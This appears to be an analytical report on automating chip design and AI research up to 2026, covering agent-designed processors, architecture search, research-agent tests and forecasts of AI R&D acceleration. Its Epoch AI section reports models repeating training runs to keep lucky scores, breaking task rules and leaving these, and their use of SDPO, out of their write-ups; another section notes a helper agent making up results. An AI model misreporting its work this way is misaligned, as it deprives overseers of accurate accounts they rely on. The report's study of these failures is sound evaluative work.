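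OpenAI published only the combined figure, so it is also unclear how much of the gain was power, speed or area. The figure could mean 14 per cent less power with nothing else changed, or improvements of about 4.5 per cent in each of the three, which multiply to 14. It comes from design tools, and OpenAI has published no measurements from a finished AMD chip.

AMD's decisions are better evidence that the gains were real. The company put some of the changes into a design it had recently sent for manufacture and added others to its production files for later products. It verified gains of less than 10 per cent on important blocks of its next flagship CPU. AMD chose which changes to use, so the ones it adopted do not show how good the typical change was. These reports also come from OpenAI, and 日本時事新聞 found no announcement by AMD.

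OpenAI also stated that the collaboration made about a year's progress in under five months, at least 2.4 times the usual pace. The effort involved is hard to judge without the number of engineers or the computing cost.

Every change had to pass a check that the block still behaved as before. This is difficult when registers move. If a multiplier now produces its result after one cycle but the surrounding circuit still reads it after two, the chip malfunctions even though the arithmetic is correct. A removed register may also have been holding data while a later stage was busy, so the new circuit loses a result only when a pause and a new request coincide. Testing a few sample inputs would miss such a fault. OpenAI used tools from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, to check behaviour and estimate PPA, but did not describe the checks in detail.

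#### Two small public processors

The RISC-V tests compared models with one another. RISC-V is a free, public set of processor instructions, and OpenAI chose two small cores that use it: PicoRV32, made for FPGAs, and Ibex, made for security chips. Each model received a core's RTL and tried to raise

instructions per second = instructions per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

OpenAI measured instructions per cycle on programs the models had not seen, and estimated clock speed with Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool. A design scored zero if it failed simulation or used more than 16 times the original area. With about 112,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on PicoRV32.

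These scores do not measure the gap between the model and experts, because the engineers behind both cores wanted small processors. A model allowed up to 16 times the area can gain speed that they deliberately gave up. The result also comes from synthesis, so it leaves out wire delay.

In the other test, the models saw only written requirements and a template for connecting the core. All five scored higher this way than when they improved the existing RTL. They may have done better because they could choose their own pipeline instead of working around an existing one. OpenAI gave another possible reason, that a new core could leave out features that hardly affect the score, such as performance counters and extra instructions. OpenAI suggested requiring those features, tightening the area limit and checking timing after layout. The two tests together took 9,881 scored runs, so the ranking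 of the models is less uncertain than what it means for real products.

### Processors designed by agents

Some startups have used AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, to design whole processors. In 2026, Verkor.io gave an agent a 219-word specification, and 12 hours later it had a RISC-V core that could run a version of Linux in simulation.

Architect Labs, in Palo Alto, went further in November 2026 with a processor called Frostbite. Its agents had no starting design. They read research papers, modelled several ideas in Python and settled on interaction nets, which date from 1990 and treat a program as a web of connected nodes. The chip runs the program by rewriting pairs of nodes. These rewrites never interfere with one another, so the chip can do many at once without complex hardware to find parallel work.

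People chose 25 test programs and let the agents tune the design on ten of them. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), a cluster of four Frostbite tiles was 4.59 times as efficient as a conventional core across all 25. On the ten tuning programs it was 6.02 times as efficient, and on the 15 unseen ones 3.83 times. The overall figure is a geometric mean:

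(6.02¹⁰ × 3.83¹⁵)^(1/25) ≈ 4.59

The 3.83 figure is the fairer one for a program that the agents did not know. It still depends on the comparison core, a simple one that Architect Labs would not name for legal reasons. That core resembles the small cores that phones use for background tasks, which are designed to save power, so it is a reasonable baseline for efficiency but a poor one for speed.

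All of Frostbite's power figures are modeled estimates, because nobody has manufactured the chip. It also cannot run existing software. Programmers must write for it in Vine, a language that another startup built, whereas a conventional core can use compilers and libraries developed over decades. The agents' first specification was 141 pages long, and the team deleted it after the first circuit showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible.

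Architect Labs' earlier chip, Redwood, shows how much a projection can add. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, reported its speed on a small language model. An FPGA version running at 250 MHz produced 12.1 tokens a second, against 28 for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano at 1,020 MHz. The company projected 49 tokens a second for a manufactured chip, 1.75 times the Jetson's speed. That is almost exactly what the FPGA's result becomes at the Jetson's clock speed:

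12.1 × 1,020 / 250 ≈ 49.4

The projection holds only if the finished chip can run about four times as fast as the FPGA version and its memory can keep up.

### Radio chips without human templates

Radio-frequency chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellite links, and designing them takes many years to learn. At these frequencies, the shape of a piece of metal affects the signal passing through it, so experts usually build from regular, symmetrical shapes whose behaviour they understand.

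Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton trained AI systems to design such chips without those templates. Toohey (2026) summarises Sengupta's account in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. The system explored possible designs much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. A diffusion model, the type of program behind many image generators, now produces a layout ready for manufacture in about six minutes. The layouts look irregular, and one amplifier resembled a QR code.

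By Sengupta's own account, the group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits in bandwidth, power and efficiency. This is a stronger kind of evidence than Frostbite's because the group built the chips and compared them with the leading expert designs. However, a research prototype does not have to meet a product's requirements for cost and reliability.

Standard cells had helped automation by limiting the designer's choices. In radio design, human templates seem to have held experts back by limiting them to shapes they could reason about and excluding better ones. The six minutes do not include the time spent training the system.

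### Why chip designers doubt full automation

At a chip-design conference in early 2026, Leon Stok, who heads design software at IBM, said that language models would not get engineers from an idea to a finished chip (Stok 2026, *Chip Design in the Era of AI & Quantum*). He posed the question about agents separately.

One of Stok's reasons came from a case in which a manager wrote a vague request and an AI assistant produced RTL that looked excellent but failed in simulation. An engineer then spent four hours debugging with the assistant and arguing over whether an instruction should take one cycle or two. The faults included wrong register values and mistimed steps. Such errors can be harder to spot in hardware code than in ordinary software, because the parts of a circuit operate at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* reports that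 Verkor's researchers saw their agent reason about Verilog as if its lines ran one after another.

Stok also quoted an argument by Claudionor Coelho that some problems in chip design grow exponentially with size, so no model with a fixed token space can solve them, however large it is. This rules out a model that must produce the perfect answer by itself, though human experts cannot solve exponential problems exactly either. It is less of an obstacle to the loop, in which separate software checks the model's output and the aim is only to beat the current design.

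However, a language model may have little to add where exact methods work. IBM's BonnCell lays out cells with mathematical solvers and guarantees the smallest possible layout for cells up to the size of a latch, a small storage circuit. It produced a layout 14 units wide for one latch after three hours of computing, while a person took a day to produce one 18 units wide.

The reports of late 2026 weaken the broadest form of Stok's answer, since Frostbite's agents did go from an idea to a layout. They do not refute the narrower form, because Frostbite exists only in simulation and AMD's engineers accepted changes to blocks of a processor whose overall design was theirs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* reports that Nvidia, which had automated cell layout with NVCell, is likewise a long way from designing chips without people.

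Verkor's researchers reported that their agent underestimated how much work some problems required. When the core missed its timing target, the agent tried to deepen the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. The researchers estimated that five to ten experts would still have to guide the system to a production-ready chip. A conventional core can occupy a large team for years, so even by that estimate the agents would do most of the work.

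## Automating AI research itself, from architecture search to research agents, 2016 to 2026

AI researchers tried to automate part of their own work before anyone asked language models to write kernels or processors. Around 2016, specialists designed image-recognition networks much as programmers wrote kernels. They changed a design by hand, trained it and kept the changes that helped. Such a network passes a picture through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of earlier layers to pick out patterns. The designer chooses the number of layers, the number and size of the filters in each, and which layers feed which others.

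### Neural architecture search

In late 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, two researchers at Google, gave these choices to a program. Their method, neural architecture search, starts from a search space, the set of networks the program may propose, which people define in advance. A second neural network, the controller, then proposes designs from that space one choice at a time. For each layer of an image network it picked a filter height and a filter width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64, and the earlier layers to connect. Leaving the connections aside, that gives

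4 × 4 × 4 = 64

versions of each layer, and about 10²⁷ different networks of 15 layers.

The software trained each proposed network from scratch and measured its accuracy on held-out images. The controller learned from that accuracy by reinforcement learning, the method Google's macro placement program later used. It favoured choices from networks that scored above the recent average.

The search trained 12,800 networks. The best had an error rate of 3.65 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small pictures into ten classes. That was slightly better than a hand-designed network of similar structure, but the best hand-designed network of the time had an error rate of 3.46 per cent. Zoph and colleagues later reported that the search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days.

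In 2017 the researchers reduced the computation needed by having the controller design only a module, called a cell, made of five blocks. For each block it chose two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. The available operations were already common in hand-designed networks, and the researchers decided how many cells to stack and where to shrink the image between them. This search took 500 GPUs four days, though the GPUs were also faster. NASNet, a larger network built by stacking the cells, named the right object in 82.7 per cent of photographs on ImageNet, a much harder test. It was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best published hand-designed network and did 28 per cent less arithmetic. Experts had competed on ImageNet for years, so the baseline was strong, and automated design had now overtaken hand design in accuracy for a given amount of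 computation.

### Random search as a baseline

The controller got the credit for these results, although nobody had measured how much the search space contributed. In 2019 and 2020, several groups tested this by sampling networks at random from the same spaces.

Random search is a stronger rival than it sounds. If a program draws 60 networks at random, the chance that at least one is among the best 5 per cent of the whole space is

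1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If most networks in the search space are good, one near the top will be very good, and a clever search can improve on it only slightly.

By 2019 most search methods reduced computation by training one large network that contained every candidate, so that the candidates shared weights. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar combined weight sharing with random search and compared the result with DARTS, a leading method. On CIFAR-10, DARTS had an error rate of 2.76 per cent and random search 2.85. On a test of predicting English text, where lower scores are better, random search scored 55.5 and DARTS 55.7. Kaicheng Yu, Christian Sciuto and colleagues found that the leading search methods did about as well on average as random choice. They also found that sharing weights distorted the ranking of candidates, so the methods were learning from a poor proxy for the candidates' actual performance.

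Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci compared eight architecture search methods on five image datasets. Many of the methods struggled to beat the average network drawn at random from their own search space. The overall layout, which people had designed, mattered more than the operations the search had picked, and the training recipe also mattered a good deal. A paper that pairs a new search method with a better recipe therefore makes the search look better than it is.

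Researchers at Facebook wrote a generator that connected a network's layers at random. The resulting networks averaged 79.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 77.1 for ResNet-50, a hand-designed network that needs a similar amount of computation. The generator still followed human rules about which operations to use and how to divide the network into stages.

Guided search did help in some tests. When Google researchers gave random search, reinforcement learning and an evolutionary method equal computing, the two guided methods did modestly better. But most of the quality came from the people who had defined the search space and filled it with parts that years of hand design had shown to work. ATLAS had the same limitation, which is why it could not find Goto's plan for using memory. In 2020 another Google team tried to remove the human contribution by evolving learning programs from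 basic mathematical operations. The search rediscovered small neural networks, the standard way of training them and a few later refinements, but it stayed far behind what people could design at the time.

### Which searched designs lasted

Some networks found by automated search became standard tools for a while. In 2019, Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le introduced EfficientNet. They used a search that weighed accuracy against the number of arithmetic operations to find a small network, then enlarged it by a fixed rule. For MobileNetV3, a network for phones, Google's engineers redesigned the slowest layers by hand after the search.

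Hand-designed networks soon competed again. In 2020 Facebook researchers studied whole families of designs, derived a few simple rules for good networks, and used them to build RegNet. Under comparable training, RegNet was as accurate as EfficientNet and up to five times as fast on GPUs. EfficientNet's search had minimised arithmetic as a proxy for running time, but running time on a GPU also depends heavily on how much intermediate data the GPU has to move. From late 2020 many vision researchers switched to the transformer, which people had designed for translation in 2017. In 2019 Google had used automated search to find a transformer that translated more accurately at the same size, but most developers kept to versions modified by hand.

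One small product of automated search has lasted in today's language models. In 2017 Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le searched for a new activation function, the simple formula that a network applies to each number between layers. The best one, which they named Swish, is

f(x) = x / (1 + e^(−βx))

where β is a constant or a learned number. Many large language models use a version with β = 1 inside a larger hand-designed unit. Two other groups had already proposed that version without any search.

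### An agent tunes its author's code

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released the program autoresearch in March 2026. It uses the same kind of loop as AlphaEvolve to change the code that trains another model, and tests each change with a short training experiment. According to Fortune (2026), the loop works when it has a single measure to optimise, a fixed time limit for each experiment, and a plain text file with instructions, constraints and a stopping rule.

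Karpathy tried it on nanochat, a personal project for training a small chatbot cheaply, after months of tuning the code by hand. The agent worked for about two days on a 12-layer model and tried about 700 changes. Some 20 of them reduced the model's error in predicting text it had not seen. Karpathy reported that the improvements added up and carried over to a 24-layer model. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

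The agent made ordinary changes. It added a missing multiplier to the part of the model that decides which earlier words matter, because without it the model spread its attention too thinly. It added a penalty to keep one group of weights small, where Karpathy had applied none. It let some layers look back over more words, a setting Karpathy had forgotten to tune. It also adjusted the weights' starting values and the optimiser, which is the rule that updates the weights.

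The agent beat the best work available for that code, so this was a crossover against one expert. It found things that one person working alone had overlooked and that a larger team might have found. Its gain was also smaller than those from some human inventions. In a public contest to train a similar small model as fast as possible, a new optimiser called Muon cut the time by 21 per cent in October 2024, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Karpathy's code already used Muon, so part of the agent's work was tuning around a human idea.

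Some critics told Fortune that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered automated machine learning, which includes architecture search. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. People still chose the metric and the file the agent could edit, and they decided that small, short experiments would be a good guide to larger ones.

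### Can a model invent a training method?

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI models could invent a method, which is a different job from tuning a program. The group looked for a recent human invention that the models could not have read about (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO is used in post-training, the stage that improves a model after it has learned to predict text.

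Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 up to 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Each model had to invent a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch then compared each new method's gain over the existing one with SDPO's gain. In a hypothetical case where the existing method scores 60 and SDPO scores 70, a new method that scores 61.5 achieves 15 per cent of SDPO's gain.

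GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Without the parts that broke the task's rules, and compared at similar training times, it achieved 15 per cent. The model seems to have copied earlier methods it had access to. Epoch put Fable 5 at 2 per cent, which amounts to no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made their results look better than they were. When progress stalled, the models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Because training is partly random, this raises the score of even a useless method. If its scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's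 write-up left them out. IBM could fairly keep the luckiest of several synthesis runs because the resulting circuit was the product, whereas a training method has to work again on the next model.

The write-ups also described the new methods in detail but barely mentioned earlier work, even where the models' reasoning drew on it. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything, which would use up some of the time the models save.

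Newer models, which had probably trained on the SDPO paper, came out before Epoch finished its write-up. They scored higher, but the test no longer measured invention. GPT-6 Astra scored best with a method based on a partial version of SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO, gave up after several poor experiments and presented another change that contributed little. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original SDPO result, so the models had trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out.

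Prior knowledge will be a recurring problem for tests like this. Any published invention soon enters the training data, so it can test only models trained before it was published. The evidence so far comes from one invention and a few models. Owen and Bye say that the 2026 models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Two unpublished questions

SDPO at least had a score, and agents do well on many research tasks that have one. Prime Intellect, for example, ran 153 trials of up to eight days each, with 18 models, on a version of the training-speed contest. The company reported that agents beat its human baseline, but doubted that the methods they found would necessarily carry over to large models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no such score.

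One way to judge open-ended work is to submit it to a conference. In 2025 a system from Sakana AI wrote three papers for a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence because reviewing is inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the successes.

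Kirgis and colleagues found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet published them. Each group wrote down its paper's main question without hinting at the answer. One question was about the structure of the characters, or personas, that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when data in a table has changed so much that a model trained on similar tables may fail. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model work for days with tools and helper agents. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and the open web to answer each question in a conference paper, which the group that wrote the question then reviewed.

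| | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (1 to 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |
| Share of the model budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References, agent's paper and original | 16 and 52 | 36 and 69 |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question on this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first ideas were also good, and both reviewers noticed that the ideas resembled their own early approaches.

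The agents gave up on ideas too early. They tested hypotheses on small data sets that they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped them after the first bad result. The agent working on tables rejected all six approaches it considered within the first 14 of its original 120 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could use the model's internal signals. Its reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours.

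The agents had also asked other AI models to review their drafts. In about fifteen rounds, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the points that human reviewers later raised, but mixed them with many minor complaints, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the AI reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected any paper, because it never saw a good one.

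Unlike Epoch's models, these agents did not inflate their results. They began with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases a helper agent made up or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

The comparison was not at equal effort, because the human researchers had spent months on the original papers and used far more GPU time. But a longer deadline alone would probably not have helped the agents, which left most of their money unspent. One declared itself finished seven hours early. The setup may have mattered more than the time limit. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This time the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real data set in place of artificial ones, but it still tested its ideas too weakly and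 contributed nothing new.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that a machine had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They published the reviews and logs so that others can check their reading. They could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch's test, the 2 per cent result may understate what the underlying model can do.

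Later results on other tasks were similar. In November 2026, METR published an update on AI models' research abilities, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The length of the tasks that models can complete kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The same month, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported that five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research problems, with 12 hours for each.

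### What the laboratories measure

The AI companies describe a much larger contribution from their own models. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. It also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures measure the amount of code, not whether it was needed, how much it improved the models or how long people spent directing and checking it.

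In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure closer to research itself, estimating that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating. The figure doesn't measure how well the work turned out, so it could rise even if Claude led mostly easy projects. Staff opinion is no more reliable. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and earlier METR research had shown that well-judged answers to such questions are hard to get.

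According to The Decoder, the share of OpenAI's computing power that went to coding models inside the company grew a hundredfold in six months, and the number of code changes and experiments per researcher rose. OpenAI acknowledges that these activity figures do not directly measure research progress.

A better measure would be the abilities of the resulting models. Google DeepMind used this measure in October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt. AI already wrote most of the company's production code, but the company reported that its internal index of model abilities had risen steadily, with no significant speed-up. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that according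 to the model's published description, it had not reached DeepMind's warning thresholds for automated research. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

For Anthropic, the evidence from finished models was different. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work inside the company, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main numbers. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests, METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9.

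METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Taken literally, that means AI added about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic's rate would have been about 1.2 times the old one:

1.9 − 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2

AI's contribution would then be a factor of about 1.6. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

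Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and part of the acceleration appears only in models the company had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. The index also covers tasks with clear answers, the kind agents do best.

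Anthropic had been more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company said in an August report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in a private version of the report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

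| Measure | What it counts | Does it capture quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | Code contributions | No |
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | Amount of code | No |
| Research work led by Claude | Who led the work, as rated by Anthropic's models | No |
| OpenAI's activity figures | Computing power, code changes and experiments | No |
| Google DeepMind's index | Abilities of successive models | Yes, for the finished models |
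| METR's estimate for Anthropic | Growth in test scores of successive models | Yes, on tasks with clear answers |

AI writes most of the code at both companies, so code alone doesn't easily explain why their results differ. At Anthropic, code per engineer rose 45-fold and the pace of model improvement roughly doubled. These two figures cover different periods, but the gap is large enough to show that code output is a poor guide to research progress. The companies also use different indices to measure model improvement, and Anthropic's gives weight to unreleased models, so their actual rates of progress may be closer than the figures suggest.

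Epoch AI has tried a finer measure. It lists more than sixty tasks that make up the work of an AI company's researchers and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The ratings are judgements, but scoring tasks separately can show coding to be far more automated than choosing a research direction, which a single percentage for the whole company would hide.

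## What the record implies for forecasts of AI research and chip development

People who study AI research disagree about whether AI agents are the beginning of machines that improve themselves or only the latest engineering tool. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on the question in July 2025. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), notes that some observers compare AI tools to modern programming languages, which replaced machine code without any explosion of progress. The history of compilers and chip tools offers a rough test of that comparison.

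### Ten jobs compared

Each gap in the table is the earliest that someone measured, sometimes years after engineers first automated the job.

| Job | First automated use | Earliest measured gap | Crossover | Scoring a result | What experts did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific programs | Early 1950s | 2 to 10 times slower | 1957–58, for ordinary programs | Cheap: run it and time it | Wrote in Fortran, tuned kernels by hand |
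| Operating systems | Early 1960s | About 2 times slower | Undated | Cheap | Kept assembly for a few critical routines |
| Placing standard cells | Before 1985 | About 30% larger, on one circuit | 1985 | Cheap, by estimated wire length | Worked on critical wires and custom circuits |
| Whole chips, against custom design | 1980s | 3 to 8 times slower | None for the fastest circuits | Slow: hours to days per run | Drew memories and critical datapaths |
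| Numerical kernels | 1997 | Up to 2.2 times slower | 2025, for one Google kernel | Cheap | Wrote one small kernel per processor |
| Synthesis settings | 2013 | Not published | By 2016 | Slow, but many runs at once | Set the goals and chose among results |
| Image-recognition networks | 2016 | 3.65% errors against 3.46% | 2017, but hand designs competed again by 2020 | Clear but expensive | Defined search spaces, then designed new networks |
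| Learned macro placement | 2020 | Worse timing in all nine public tests | None on public circuits | Slow, or by a weak proxy | Kept placing macros |
| Standard-cell layout | 2021 | 8% of cells unfinished | By 2026 | Cheap: cell width and a rule check | Drew the unfinished cells |
| Open-ended AI research | 2025 | Two papers, both rejected | None yet | Slow, by human judgement | Chose questions and checked results |

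The average delay in past cases depends on which cases are included, so a forecaster could defend applying 3.5 years, 8.4 years, or 12 or more to AI research. Scientific programs, synthesis settings, image networks and cell layout took roughly five, three, one and five years to cross over, an average of 3.5. Adding the 28 years for numerical kernels raises the average to 8.4. Both averages leave out the slowest cases, because a job that has not crossed over has no delay to count. Custom chip design had gone about 30 years without a general crossover by 2013, so including it brings the average to at least 12.

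The table also has only ten cases, and engineers remember them because something notable happened. Knuth and Trabb Pardo traced about twenty early programming languages and systems, but the crossover people remember is Fortran's. Companies have little reason to write up automation projects they dropped. The cases are not independent either, since Google's researchers produced three of the more recent ones. The table is therefore better for testing arguments about why automation is fast or slow than for estimating a date.

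### Reasons to expect slow or partial automation

In most cases where automation quickly overtook experts, software could easily score its own results. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI research as a ladder, from software and hardware engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and thinking of ideas, to setting research strategy at the top. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues have since tested whether agents can come up with good ideas, and the agents did badly. On this evidence, the upper rungs resemble macro placement, where programs were trained on a weak proxy and experts stayed ahead.

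Automation can still overtake experts when each result takes a long time to measure. IBM's program for choosing synthesis settings needed hours or days for each run, but it overtook designers within a few years because IBM could do many runs at once. An AI company can test an idea by training a model with it, so the number of ideas it can test depends largely on its computing power. Research strategy is harder to evaluate, because a decision to fund one line of research may take a year to succeed or fail, and nobody sees what the alternative would have produced.

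The best human experts have kept a lasting lead over automation in some work, which is another reason for doubt. Even an excellent automated chip could not recover the speed that custom designers gained from special circuit styles, and specialists were still writing video kernels in assembly in 2025. Even so, automation took over most of the work, because few customers needed the very best circuit. AI research could follow the same pattern if progress comes mostly from hundreds of small improvements, because agents slightly worse than the best researchers could do most of that work. Such agents would be worth much less if progress comes mostly from a few inventions such as the transformer.

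Earlier tools also depended on options that experts had given them. ATLAS could not find Goto's plan for using memory, and architecture search owed much of its success to the people who defined its choices. Numerical kernels show how much this matters. They are among the easiest things in the table to score, yet automation took 28 years to overtake hand-tuning. The Google kernel came from a language model, which has no fixed list of options, so the objection is weaker for language models, but it still applies. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have built its method from earlier ones, so published human work may act as a much larger search space.

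Finally, automation has tended to create new work for experts. When software took over layout, engineers began tuning the software, and when IBM automated the tuning, they set its goals. Toner and colleagues call this the expanding-pie model, in which people keep finding that further progress needs something AI cannot yet do. They set it beside three other possibilities:

- In the explosion model, AI automates a growing share of research, each gain speeds up the next, and productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold and more.
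- In the fizzle model, AI also automates a growing share, but each improvement is harder to find than the last, and abilities level off early.
- In the Amdahl's law model, the parts that AI cannot do set the pace. If people still do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can never go more than five times as fast, even if the rest takes no time.

The older cases in the table look like a mixture of Amdahl's law and the expanding pie. Better compilers helped people write the next compiler, but the gains did not compound because people still had to think of each new optimisation. The explosion model requires a tool that can also come up with new optimisations.

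### Reasons to expect fast automation

The argument for fast progress also rests on easy scoring. Once a reliable score existed, automation sometimes caught up with experts in only a few years, and AI research has more such scores than most sciences. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel built a forecast on this idea in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). He points to mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI still showed little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved the prize problem without that ability.

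Patel argues that the missing ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a new concept more than a list of proved conjectures. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works. Patel attributes much of the field's progress to persistence and to connecting ideas from neighbouring areas. As an example, Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier because many had already identified its central idea.

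The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a computer can check a formal proof exactly and with little computation, whereas a training experiment uses more computing power, gives a slightly different result each time and may not hold for a larger model. Epoch AI's task was well scoped and had a score, yet both models fell far short of the human method. This is evidence that a score alone is not enough. But the models were a few months older than the best models of November 2026, and one test cannot show how long a score alone will remain insufficient.

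A better argument for expecting shorter delays is that language models learn across tasks. The Fortran compiler and TimberWolf, which placed cells on chips, each did one job, so engineers had to build a new tool for each job and wait for it to improve. The same family of language models now writes kernels, edits circuits and runs experiments. Toner and colleagues found that each new generation of models took on tasks that had previously needed people. If one improvement in a model shortens the delay in many jobs, the delays in the table are too long to be a good guide for AI.

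In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster concedes that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this reduces their productivity. A researcher who spends six months on a project knows far more about it at the end, while a model mostly has what was in its training data and what someone gives it. Specialists such as Goto gained much of their advantage from years of work on one problem.

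### A model of quality and quantity

Automated work can be worse than expert work and still speed up progress, if there is enough of it. A simple formula shows how much worse it can be. It is only an illustration:

progress = s × N^a × C^(1−a)

Here N is the amount of research labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and s is the quality of the automated work relative to expert work. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much progress depends on labour rather than computing power. Before automation, s, N and C all equal 1, so progress does too.

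Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 16, which is Chinnery's estimate of the ASIC flow's advantage in design productivity. Computing power stays the same, and the automated work is half as good as the experts' (s = 0.5). If *a* is 0.4, progress becomes

0.5 × 16^0.4 ≈ 0.5 × 3.03 ≈ 1.5

and if *a* is 0.6, it becomes

0.5 × 16^0.6 ≈ 0.5 × 5.28 ≈ 2.6

Progress stays at 1 when s equals 1 / N^a. This break-even quality is 0.33 for the first value of *a* and 0.19 for the second. With 16 times as much labour, automated researchers could therefore keep research at its old pace if they were about a third as good as people in the first case, or a fifth as good in the second.

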